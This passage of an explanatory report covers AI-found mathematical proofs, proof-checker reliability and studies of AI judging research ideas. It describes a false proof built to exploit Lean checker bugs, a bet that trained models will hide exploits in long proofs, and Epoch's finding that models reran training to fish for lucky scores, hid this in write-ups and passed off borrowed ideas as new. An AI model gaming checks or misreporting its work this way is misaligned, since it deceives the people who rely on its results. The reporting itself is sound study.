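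A week-old version of a second checker, nanoda, also accepted the false proof, because of a different bug that its developers had just fixed. Chris Bailey had written nanoda independently, in another programming language. The proof's invalid expression was in the one place Lean's kernel did not check, and it had a form that the old nanoda accepted. Someone who knows both bugs can build a proof to fit them, so the chance of both checkers failing can be much higher than if their errors were random and independent. In that case, if each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, both would accept only one in a million. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

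It is unclear how much of this the AI found. According to skybrian's excerpts, Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug became public just beforehand, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. A LessWrong post by Max and Thomas, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, instead describes the episode as a stunt that Kumar knowingly staged to promote a company that uses a rival checker. The post adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see that it cheated. The episode is therefore good evidence that a checker can have exploitable flaws, but weak evidence that an AI will exploit them unprompted.

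AI models can help people find such bugs. Another Lean release note, from July 22, credits Patrick Hulin with finding a different kernel bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator was not vulnerable to that bug.

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a false proof will get past expert reviewers within a year of their post. Max wins if someone publishes an AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and at least 48 hours pass before anyone discovers a flaw. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a theorem statement that doesn't quite mean what it should. Max expects this to happen because companies train models on problems that Lean can check, and such training has repeatedly produced models that cheat.

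Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code professionally, also expects models to cheat but thinks experts will catch them in time. An exploit usually needs unusual commands that a text search can find, and reviewers can examine a suspicious proof in many ways. For instance, writing out the invalid definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code immediately causes an error. Thomas is less confident about very long proofs, because a model can write 100 million lines of code and hide the exploit anywhere in them.

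## Mathematics, where a proof can be checked by machine

Lean's bug was an exception, and false positives rarely limit a search that uses a proof checker. In 2026, AI companies took advantage of this to search for proofs on a larger scale than anyone had attempted.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Someone wants to know whether any of the numbers 12, 19, 27, 34, 45, 58, 71 and 83 add up to exactly 150. One way to find out is to try each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible groups. But if a friend suggests 34, 45 and 71, two additions confirm the answer. A list of 60 numbers has about 10¹⁸ groups. A computer that tried a billion a second would take about 37 years to try them all, while checking one suggested group takes at most 59 additions. Cleverer methods exist, but no known method stays fast for every list as the lists and the numbers in them get longer.

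Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast method can answer. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a fast method can check. For example, if the question is whether any numbers in a list add up to 150, finding 34, 45 and 71 in the list is evidence for "yes". Every question in P is also in NP, because a computer that can quickly find the answer doesn't need the evidence. The P versus NP problem asks whether every question in NP is also in P, so that any answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

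The gap between finding a solution and checking one may still be smaller than people used to assume. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on October 26, 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a standard NP problem: deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with n. If it is false, the time grows more slowly, but it could still grow faster than any fixed power of n, as 2 to the power √n does, so P versus NP remains open.

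Checking can also be as hard as finding. No group of the eight numbers above adds up to 152, but examining one group can't prove this. The obvious way to check is to try all 256, which is as much work as answering the question from scratch. Sometimes there is a shortcut, as when all the numbers are even and the total is odd. But nobody knows of a kind of short proof that works whenever the answer is no. Claims that something is the best are hard to check for the same reason, because they involve all the alternatives. Checking that a chess move is the best available may require exploring as many lines of play as choosing it did.

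A proof can replace a search through every case. Nobody could examine every whole number, but a proof that there is no largest prime takes only a few lines. If a proof spells out every step, the work of checking it depends mostly on its length, while the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length.

### A counterexample that fits on three lines

A counterexample can be even easier to check than a proof. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3x²y, to turn each list of n numbers into another list of n numbers. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map sends any two points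 to different places, however far apart they are, so that another polynomial map can undo it.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions and credited the company's model Claude Fable with work leading to it. The map sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

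Anyone with a pocket calculator can confirm that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A short calculation shows that its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the counterexample with Isabelle, another proof checker. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), is dated the day of the announcement.

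The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" but thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. The determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant one, and all of them had to cancel. (Tao gives 1,299, but the formula in the post gives 1,329.) The map consists of three polynomials, and a general polynomial of the same degree has 120 coefficients, so a search would have to choose 360. Even if each coefficient had to be a whole number from −12 to 12, there would be about 10⁵⁰³ maps to try, so a program that tested each one quickly would still have no realistic chance of finding this one.

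### What a proof checker guarantees

Most mathematical results take far more work to check than three formulas. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, but mathematicians soon used it to check proofs too, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean checks a proof the same way whether it comes from a careful mathematician or from a model that tried thousands of flawed arguments first.

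The kernel checks that the formal statement in the file follows from the axioms. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the intended one, which is easy to get wrong because formal definitions don't always match ordinary usage. In Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, dividing by zero gives zero, so Lean will accept a proof that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0. The proof is valid, but it uses a different definition of division from the one taught in school.

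A proof checker can save a great deal of reading. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each result. The company estimated that finding all the solutions would cost about $2,000 at its usual prices for one of its models. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, checking the translation into Lean requires reading twelve formal statements, compared with 249 pages of manuscripts.

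The kernel also doesn't check whether the Lean code matches the accompanying paper. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down under them. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which OpenAI published on September 8, 2026 along with a Lean version, presents a proof that it can. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17.

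A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. In that case the problem is solved, but mathematicians who read the paper to understand the verified proof are studying a different argument that Lean hasn't checked.

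Checking a proof by machine doesn't settle who deserves credit for it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem, and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Machine checking also doesn't show whether a theorem is worth having, as Hao Wang found in 1958 when his program printed true statements faster than he could find a use for them.

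### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and that most results came from one fixed procedure. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

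If each family had solved exactly one problem, the model's success rate would be about 9%, which is very high for open questions. The real rate could be higher or lower. One family may cover several problems, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argues that OpenAI should also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

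Many of the results are substantial. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the Substack thezvi, cites a count by Proof of Atlas in which the release solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. One result is a new method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, an operation that takes up much of the world's computing. For very large tables, the number of steps it needs grows roughly as n to the power 2.25, compared with 2.37 for the previous best known method. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

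About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. A sign error in one of the three invalidated a central argument in that manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to Mowshowitz. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes OpenAI as saying an internal audit found the problem, while Infobae credits outside experts.

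The low withdrawal rate, three out of 722, reflects only errors that someone found within a day. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and a few proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. Mowshowitz argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found more. But they had barely started reading the papers at the time, so the small number of mistakes found was not yet strong evidence. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that even going through the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, was overwhelming.

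The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae, he found only seven relevant, and just one had a Lean proof. The figures reflect one expert's interests and may not be typical of the release. But even if all thirty had come with formal proofs, he would still have had to look through them to find the seven that mattered to him.

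Some of the papers were also hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in an article republished by ACS (2026), the Australian Computer Society, that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems and told her that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, and its response described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". Without a formal check or an expert's review, a reader can't tell whether the proof or the model's assessment is wrong. Reviewing a long technical paper can take years, while producing a result took an average of three hours of computing.

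Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have kept the sign error out of the first batch, but it would also have held back more than half of the main results, most of which Sutherland expects to be right or fixable. Townsend's order is clearly better for someone who wants to build on a theorem immediately. Someone looking for new ideas may prefer to see everything and accept a few mistakes, as long as the unverified papers are clearly labeled.

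### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the October results was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at points whose first coordinate (the "real part") is exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's model showed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Six weeks later, on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

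He published the proof as about 17.4 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with a four-page note. Someone who read one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need more than eight years to finish. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the proof checker nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes and another independent checker, con-leche, in just over three. Finding the proof had taken Alpöge and Claude about six weeks.

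The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 21. Their statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), covers both the proof and the formal statement of the hypothesis. Because Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof in July, they also ran several other checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The communities ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof so that no program hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere. The false Collatz disproof had depended on such a program.

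Confirming the formal statement was comparatively easy because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that reviewers confirmed that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib defines it, and used two comparison tools to rule out an easier substitute. A proof can also assume what it is supposed to prove, so Sutherland checked which axioms this one relied on and found only Lean's three standard ones. Alpöge had not written a full paper, so there was no paper that could differ from the code, as one had with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

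Without such a check, even a much shorter proof can take longer to confirm. In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem by showing that the Yang–Mills theory used in physics exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. According to Hindustan Times, the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, decides what to do with it. Outsiders have to wait for the committee's decision, whereas dozens of them had compiled 17 million lines for themselves within a day of Alpöge's release.

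The Lean check convinced mathematicians that the Riemann hypothesis is true without helping them see why. In ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto calls the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but adds that no human understands it yet. Even Alpöge, who chose the general approach, admitted that he wasn't an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He later wrote that the code was "full of garbage", even though it compiled, and that he expected most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone found a simpler proof.

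Other mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in that state. The Hindustan Times reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to publish a proof one doesn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge. Borrowing an image from Litt, he compared the proof to a volume in a library that holds every possible book. Alpöge had found the volume and didn't claim to have written it. In Borges's version of that library, finding the book would be the whole difficulty. Calegari thinks finding this one allows the work on the Riemann hypothesis to begin.

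A certified proof is useful even before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the hypothesis, and those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption. But few mathematicians had doubted the hypothesis, so they had hoped for new ideas more than confirmation. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard of the University of Oxford, who was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

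### What a solved problem is worth

On September 11, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a letter objecting to the use of famous problems as a benchmark for AI. Tao, who signed it, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems but describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

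In other words, the signatories regard the number of solved problems as a proxy for understanding. It used to be a good one, because solving a famous problem almost always required new insights, which other mathematicians could study, simplify and eventually teach. If a model solves a problem with a proof that nobody can follow, the number rises without the understanding it used to indicate. They also worry about what people miss when they don't do the work themselves. One signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared this in Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* to being dropped on the summit of Mount Everest instead of climbing it.

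The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the letter but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and later understood that topic much better when a teacher introduced it. So he accepts that people learn from working on problems they don't solve. He disagrees that understanding is the single primary goal, because some mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems and see understanding as a means to that end.

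In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and some proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He therefore sees machine-verified theorems as additional tools. His argument is convincing to someone who only needs to use a result, but much less convincing to someone who, like Maynard, hoped that the proof would contain ideas that work elsewhere.

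M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities and journals rewarded output long before AI. Departments count papers and citations, so it would be strange to blame machines for efficiently producing what mathematicians' own institutions reward. This suggests that output was already an imperfect proxy for understanding and that AI has made its faults much more harmful, though it doesn't refute the letter. Doğan thinks the signatories missed a chance to push mathematicians to change how they reward each other's work.

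There is some evidence against the letter's most pessimistic prediction. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about the number of pairs of points that can lie exactly one unit apart. The result gave other researchers something to work with instead of destroying fertile ground. By August, OpenAI could list five papers that built on it, including one showing that another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, is false for the real numbers.

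The Jacobian counterexample also soon had a human explanation, which Tao published the day after the announcement. It starts with the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different roots splits into such a pair in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear part, so three inputs lead to the same output. This explains much of what had looked like a coincidence, although Tao still had no fully satisfying geometric reason for one crucial step. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations, so models can help people understand results as well as produce them.

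Both examples are unusually favorable, however, because the problems are famous and one of the world's leading mathematicians took the time to explain a three-line counterexample. Mathematicians can't be expected to give that much attention to each of the hundreds of manuscripts in the October release. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results. The independent group of mathematicians that advised the company on the release told Mediafax (*OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*) that publication is only a first step in human understanding of the work.

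Formal checking is getting easier to scale. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how AI agents at the startup Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The project covers algebraic geometry, a field previously largely missing from formal mathematics. As such libraries grow, researchers will find it easier to write new results in Lean, and the share of AI proofs without a formal check will probably fall. Companies can then expand their searches much further without publishing many false theorems. But that won't help someone like Buzzard pick out the results that matter any faster, or help someone like Tao explain them faster. Wherever mathematicians have a sound checker, judging which results matter and understanding them are now harder to scale than producing correct proofs.

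## Judging research ideas before and after they are carried out

Most fields have no equivalent of a proof checker. Testing an idea in AI research can take a skilled person months of experiments, so people usually have to choose which ideas to pursue based on a short description. A few studies have checked how good those choices are by having someone carry out the ideas.

### Rating proposals on paper

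In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from people with ideas from a language model. They recruited 104 language-processing researchers, of whom 49 wrote one proposal each and 79 reviewed proposals, with 24 doing both. All the ideas were about prompting, or finding better ways to word requests to a language model. Such projects need little computing power, so other researchers could later carry them out.

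The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, repeating itself more and more as it went on. After a program removed near-duplicates, about 200 ideas per topic were left, or 5% of the raw count. The model ranked what remained by comparing proposals in pairs, and the top-ranked ones went to the reviewers. One of the researchers also picked 49 proposals by hand from the same pool, and only 17 of them were among the model's top-ranked ones.

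Si and colleagues used a language model to put every proposal into the same style, to hide who had written what. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the two kinds apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. The reviewers then scored each proposal from 1 to 10.

| Average score | People's ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
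| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Novelty was the only measure on which both sets of model ideas beat people's ideas in all three of the study's statistical tests. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people, because 37 of the 49 writers came up with their idea on the spot. On average, they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so the study compared the model's best-looking proposals with fairly ordinary human ones.

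The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). A proposal therefore lost little by being hard to carry out, which is another reason to score impact and feasibility separately.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of all proposals, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two major AI conferences agreed more often, 66.0% of the time at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR 2024. Reviewers of proposals have to guess the results that reviewers of finished papers can see.

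### Two committees, the same papers

Experts often disagree about research even when they can see the results. NeurIPS has tested this twice. In 2014, the organizers sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees and accepted a paper if either committee wanted it (Cortes and Lawrence (2021), *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 organizers repeated the experiment with a random tenth of submissions (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

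*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the two experiments. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organizers had run the process again.

The last two figures are consistent because conferences reject most papers. Suppose two committees each accept 24 of the same 100 papers and disagree about 24. Each committee must have rejected 12 of the other's choices, or half. If both had picked their 24 papers at random, they would have disagreed about 36 or 37, and each would have rejected about 18 of the other's choices. So the real committees agreed clearly more often than they would have by chance, but a paper near the borderline still needed luck to be accepted.

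Reviewers can also agree without being accurate. Two committees could agree perfectly because they share a taste for fashionable topics, just as several language models can make the same mistake. Checking accuracy requires comparing the ratings with an outcome.

### What happened when researchers did the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same three researchers, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), obtained such outcomes by having 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. Each participant received a random idea within their preferred topics and didn't know whether it came from a person or the model. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. They could change details of the experiments, such as which data to use, but not the proposed method. Each then submitted code and a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing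 where the ideas had come from.

| Average score | People's ideas, on paper | People's ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, on paper | Model's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, while people's ideas dropped only on the overall score, and by much less. The model's ideas had scored higher than people's on all four measures, but ended up lower on all four. With so few ideas, that final gap could be due to chance, but there is much stronger evidence that the model's ideas dropped further than people's.

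Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the difference. The reviewers thought the papers in both groups followed the original ideas about equally well, and they gave the code the same average rating. The model had proposed more impractical studies, such as paying native speakers to rate many answers. In six projects the researchers replaced human raters with automatic ones, which could have made the results less interesting. But the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those projects out.

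The main failure was in the judgments of the written proposals. Many of the first reviewers scored a proposal on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. The later reviewers could see when a method barely improved on a simple alternative. They also noticed problems that the first group had almost entirely missed, including heavy computing requirements and a lack of comparisons with earlier methods. The optimizer's curse may also explain part of the drop, because the model's proposals were the best-looking of about 200 per topic, while each person wrote only one.

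Someone choosing among ideas most needs the first scores to predict the later ones within each group, but they hardly did. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for people's ideas and −0.09 for the model's. For excitement, the correlation among the model's ideas was −0.32, so those rated most exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterward.

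A correlation of 0.16 between scores and results helps very little in a search. If scores follow a normal distribution, picking the highest-scoring of 100 proposals gives an expected result 0.16 × 2.51 = 0.40 standard deviations above average. Carrying out two proposals chosen at random and keeping the better one gives 0.56.

But 19 ideas are far too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The true value for people's ideas could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.57. At the upper end, the top-rated idea out of 100 would be 1.4 standard deviations above average, which would make the reviews well worth having. Disagreement among the second group of reviewers also makes any prediction look less accurate than it is. All of the ideas were about prompting, so the result may not carry over to fields where experts have better theories about what will work.

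### Models as judges of ideas

In their first study, Si and colleagues also tested whether language models could judge proposals. They rewrote papers submitted to ICLR 2024 as proposals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one from a pair 71.4% of the time. When they used the same method on the proposals in their study, it matched the reviewers' division into top and bottom quarters only 53.3% of the time. Four other automatic judges did worse, and one scored 43.3%.

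The higher figure may be misleading, because a proposal written after the experiments is likely to describe a version of the idea that worked, and the model's training data may have included some of the conference's decisions. The lower figure is also hard to interpret, because the human reviewers agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time. Neither the best model nor the reviewers did much better than guessing, and since there were at most 74 proposals in the two quarters, the difference between them comes to about two proposals.

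Models and people may also judge ideas by different criteria. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research which found that model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with reviews by experts. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study cared a lot about novelty, so different criteria could explain some of the disagreement.

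Models that judge research ideas can be trained and tested on results instead of opinions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public rankings, each comparing methods on a particular test. Given a goal and two ideas, a model must predict which idea scored higher, so the correct answer doesn't depend on what reviewers like. But ideas that fail completely seldom appear in public rankings, so learning to choose between two methods that worked may not help much in judging untested ideas.

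Another approach is to see whether researchers later pursue the ideas that a model predicts. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature on a topic up to a certain date, asked for up to five ideas, and compared these with later papers. They did this 624 times across 52 topics. Two small models from the Qwen2.5 family beat GPT-4.1, while a newer Qwen model did worse than GPT-4.1. A separate assessment found that the Qwen2.5 models made broader predictions, which are more likely to match some later paper, but Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the advantage came from this. The test also measures an idea's popularity rather than its quality, so a model could do well by predicting fads that lead nowhere.

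### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers usually try something small, look at the result and decide what to do next. They rarely have to make a single, final judgment of an idea before testing it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models work in this step-by-step way on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and modeling human preferences.

To separate judgment from programming skill, they had the model being tested only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. They gave the same tasks and the same coding model to 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. The experts and models all had 40 hours of computing time on one graphics chip (GPU). A model counted as twice as efficient if it took 20 hours to reach a score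 that the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. It refused to do one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result. Claude Fable 5.1's ratio was about 1.7 on the remaining seven tasks, but its interval included values below 1, so it may not have been better than the experts.

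This is strong evidence that a model can judge experiments well, and not only generate ideas. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and a clear score, so the model could start with mediocre guesses and improve them after seeing how each experiment turned out. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' first study had no chance to do this. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the research problems, so they didn't test whether the model could pick problems worth solving, which is part of their definition of research taste.

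### Reinventing a training method

Other tests have given models more of the research process to handle. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a method recently published by human researchers that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

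On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO had achieved. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training and excluding gains that violated the spirit of the task. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own write-ups made the methods look much better. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs so that some would score well by chance, and then reported those. This is the optimizer's curse again, but here the models' transcripts show they knew it would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also presented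 borrowed ideas as new. Anyone relying on the write-ups could easily have accepted two useless methods, so a person had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of having a machine do the research.

The models probably lacked ideas, but that can't be the whole explanation, because models that knew about SDPO also fell short. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently learned about the method during training. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from, but still didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 started to build the method and gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 fell short even with access to the paper.

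Fable 5.1 therefore rejected an idea that was known to work. If its version of the method contained a mistake, the experiments gave it a good reason to stop, so the rejection may not reflect bad judgment. When an experiment fails, a researcher often can't tell whether the idea or the code is at fault, so better programmers have an advantage in judging ideas by trying them.

The test has covered only one method so far, and that method had succeeded. Many human researchers who try to beat a strong existing technique also fail, so 15% of a published success isn't the same as 15% of what a typical researcher would achieve.

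### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents more open-ended questions, with no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers by human researchers and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given unexpected data. The agent had six days, $3,000 for the language model and more money for computing. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results.

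They rejected both papers, scoring one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing computing environments that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The graders found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, but the agents were bad at deciding when to give up on an idea and when to keep it. In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches and dismissed all of them within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. Its experiments were too small to justify dismissing them. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't work, which one grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". In the project on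 personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Because the agents started with their most ambitious idea and rejected ideas too quickly, they ended up with the weakest ones.

In effect, the agents' quick tests had a low true positive rate, which matters much more with six candidates than with thousands.

The agents also got plenty of criticism and made little use of it. They could send drafts to a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and to outside AI reviewing tools. The second copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it mixed the serious ones with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports. Neither agent started over,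 even though both had spent less than half of their language model budget.

A second run of the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways, so it is less likely that one model or one badly designed tool caused the failures. But two questions are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed them toward writing up a negative result.

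Kirgis and colleagues see the AI reviews as a hopeful sign, because a model that can reliably recognize bad research could help train models to do better research. They add that their experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers do this reliably. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. A better test would also give the same reviewers papers that experts had accepted.

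## Ways to get more from a limited ability to judge

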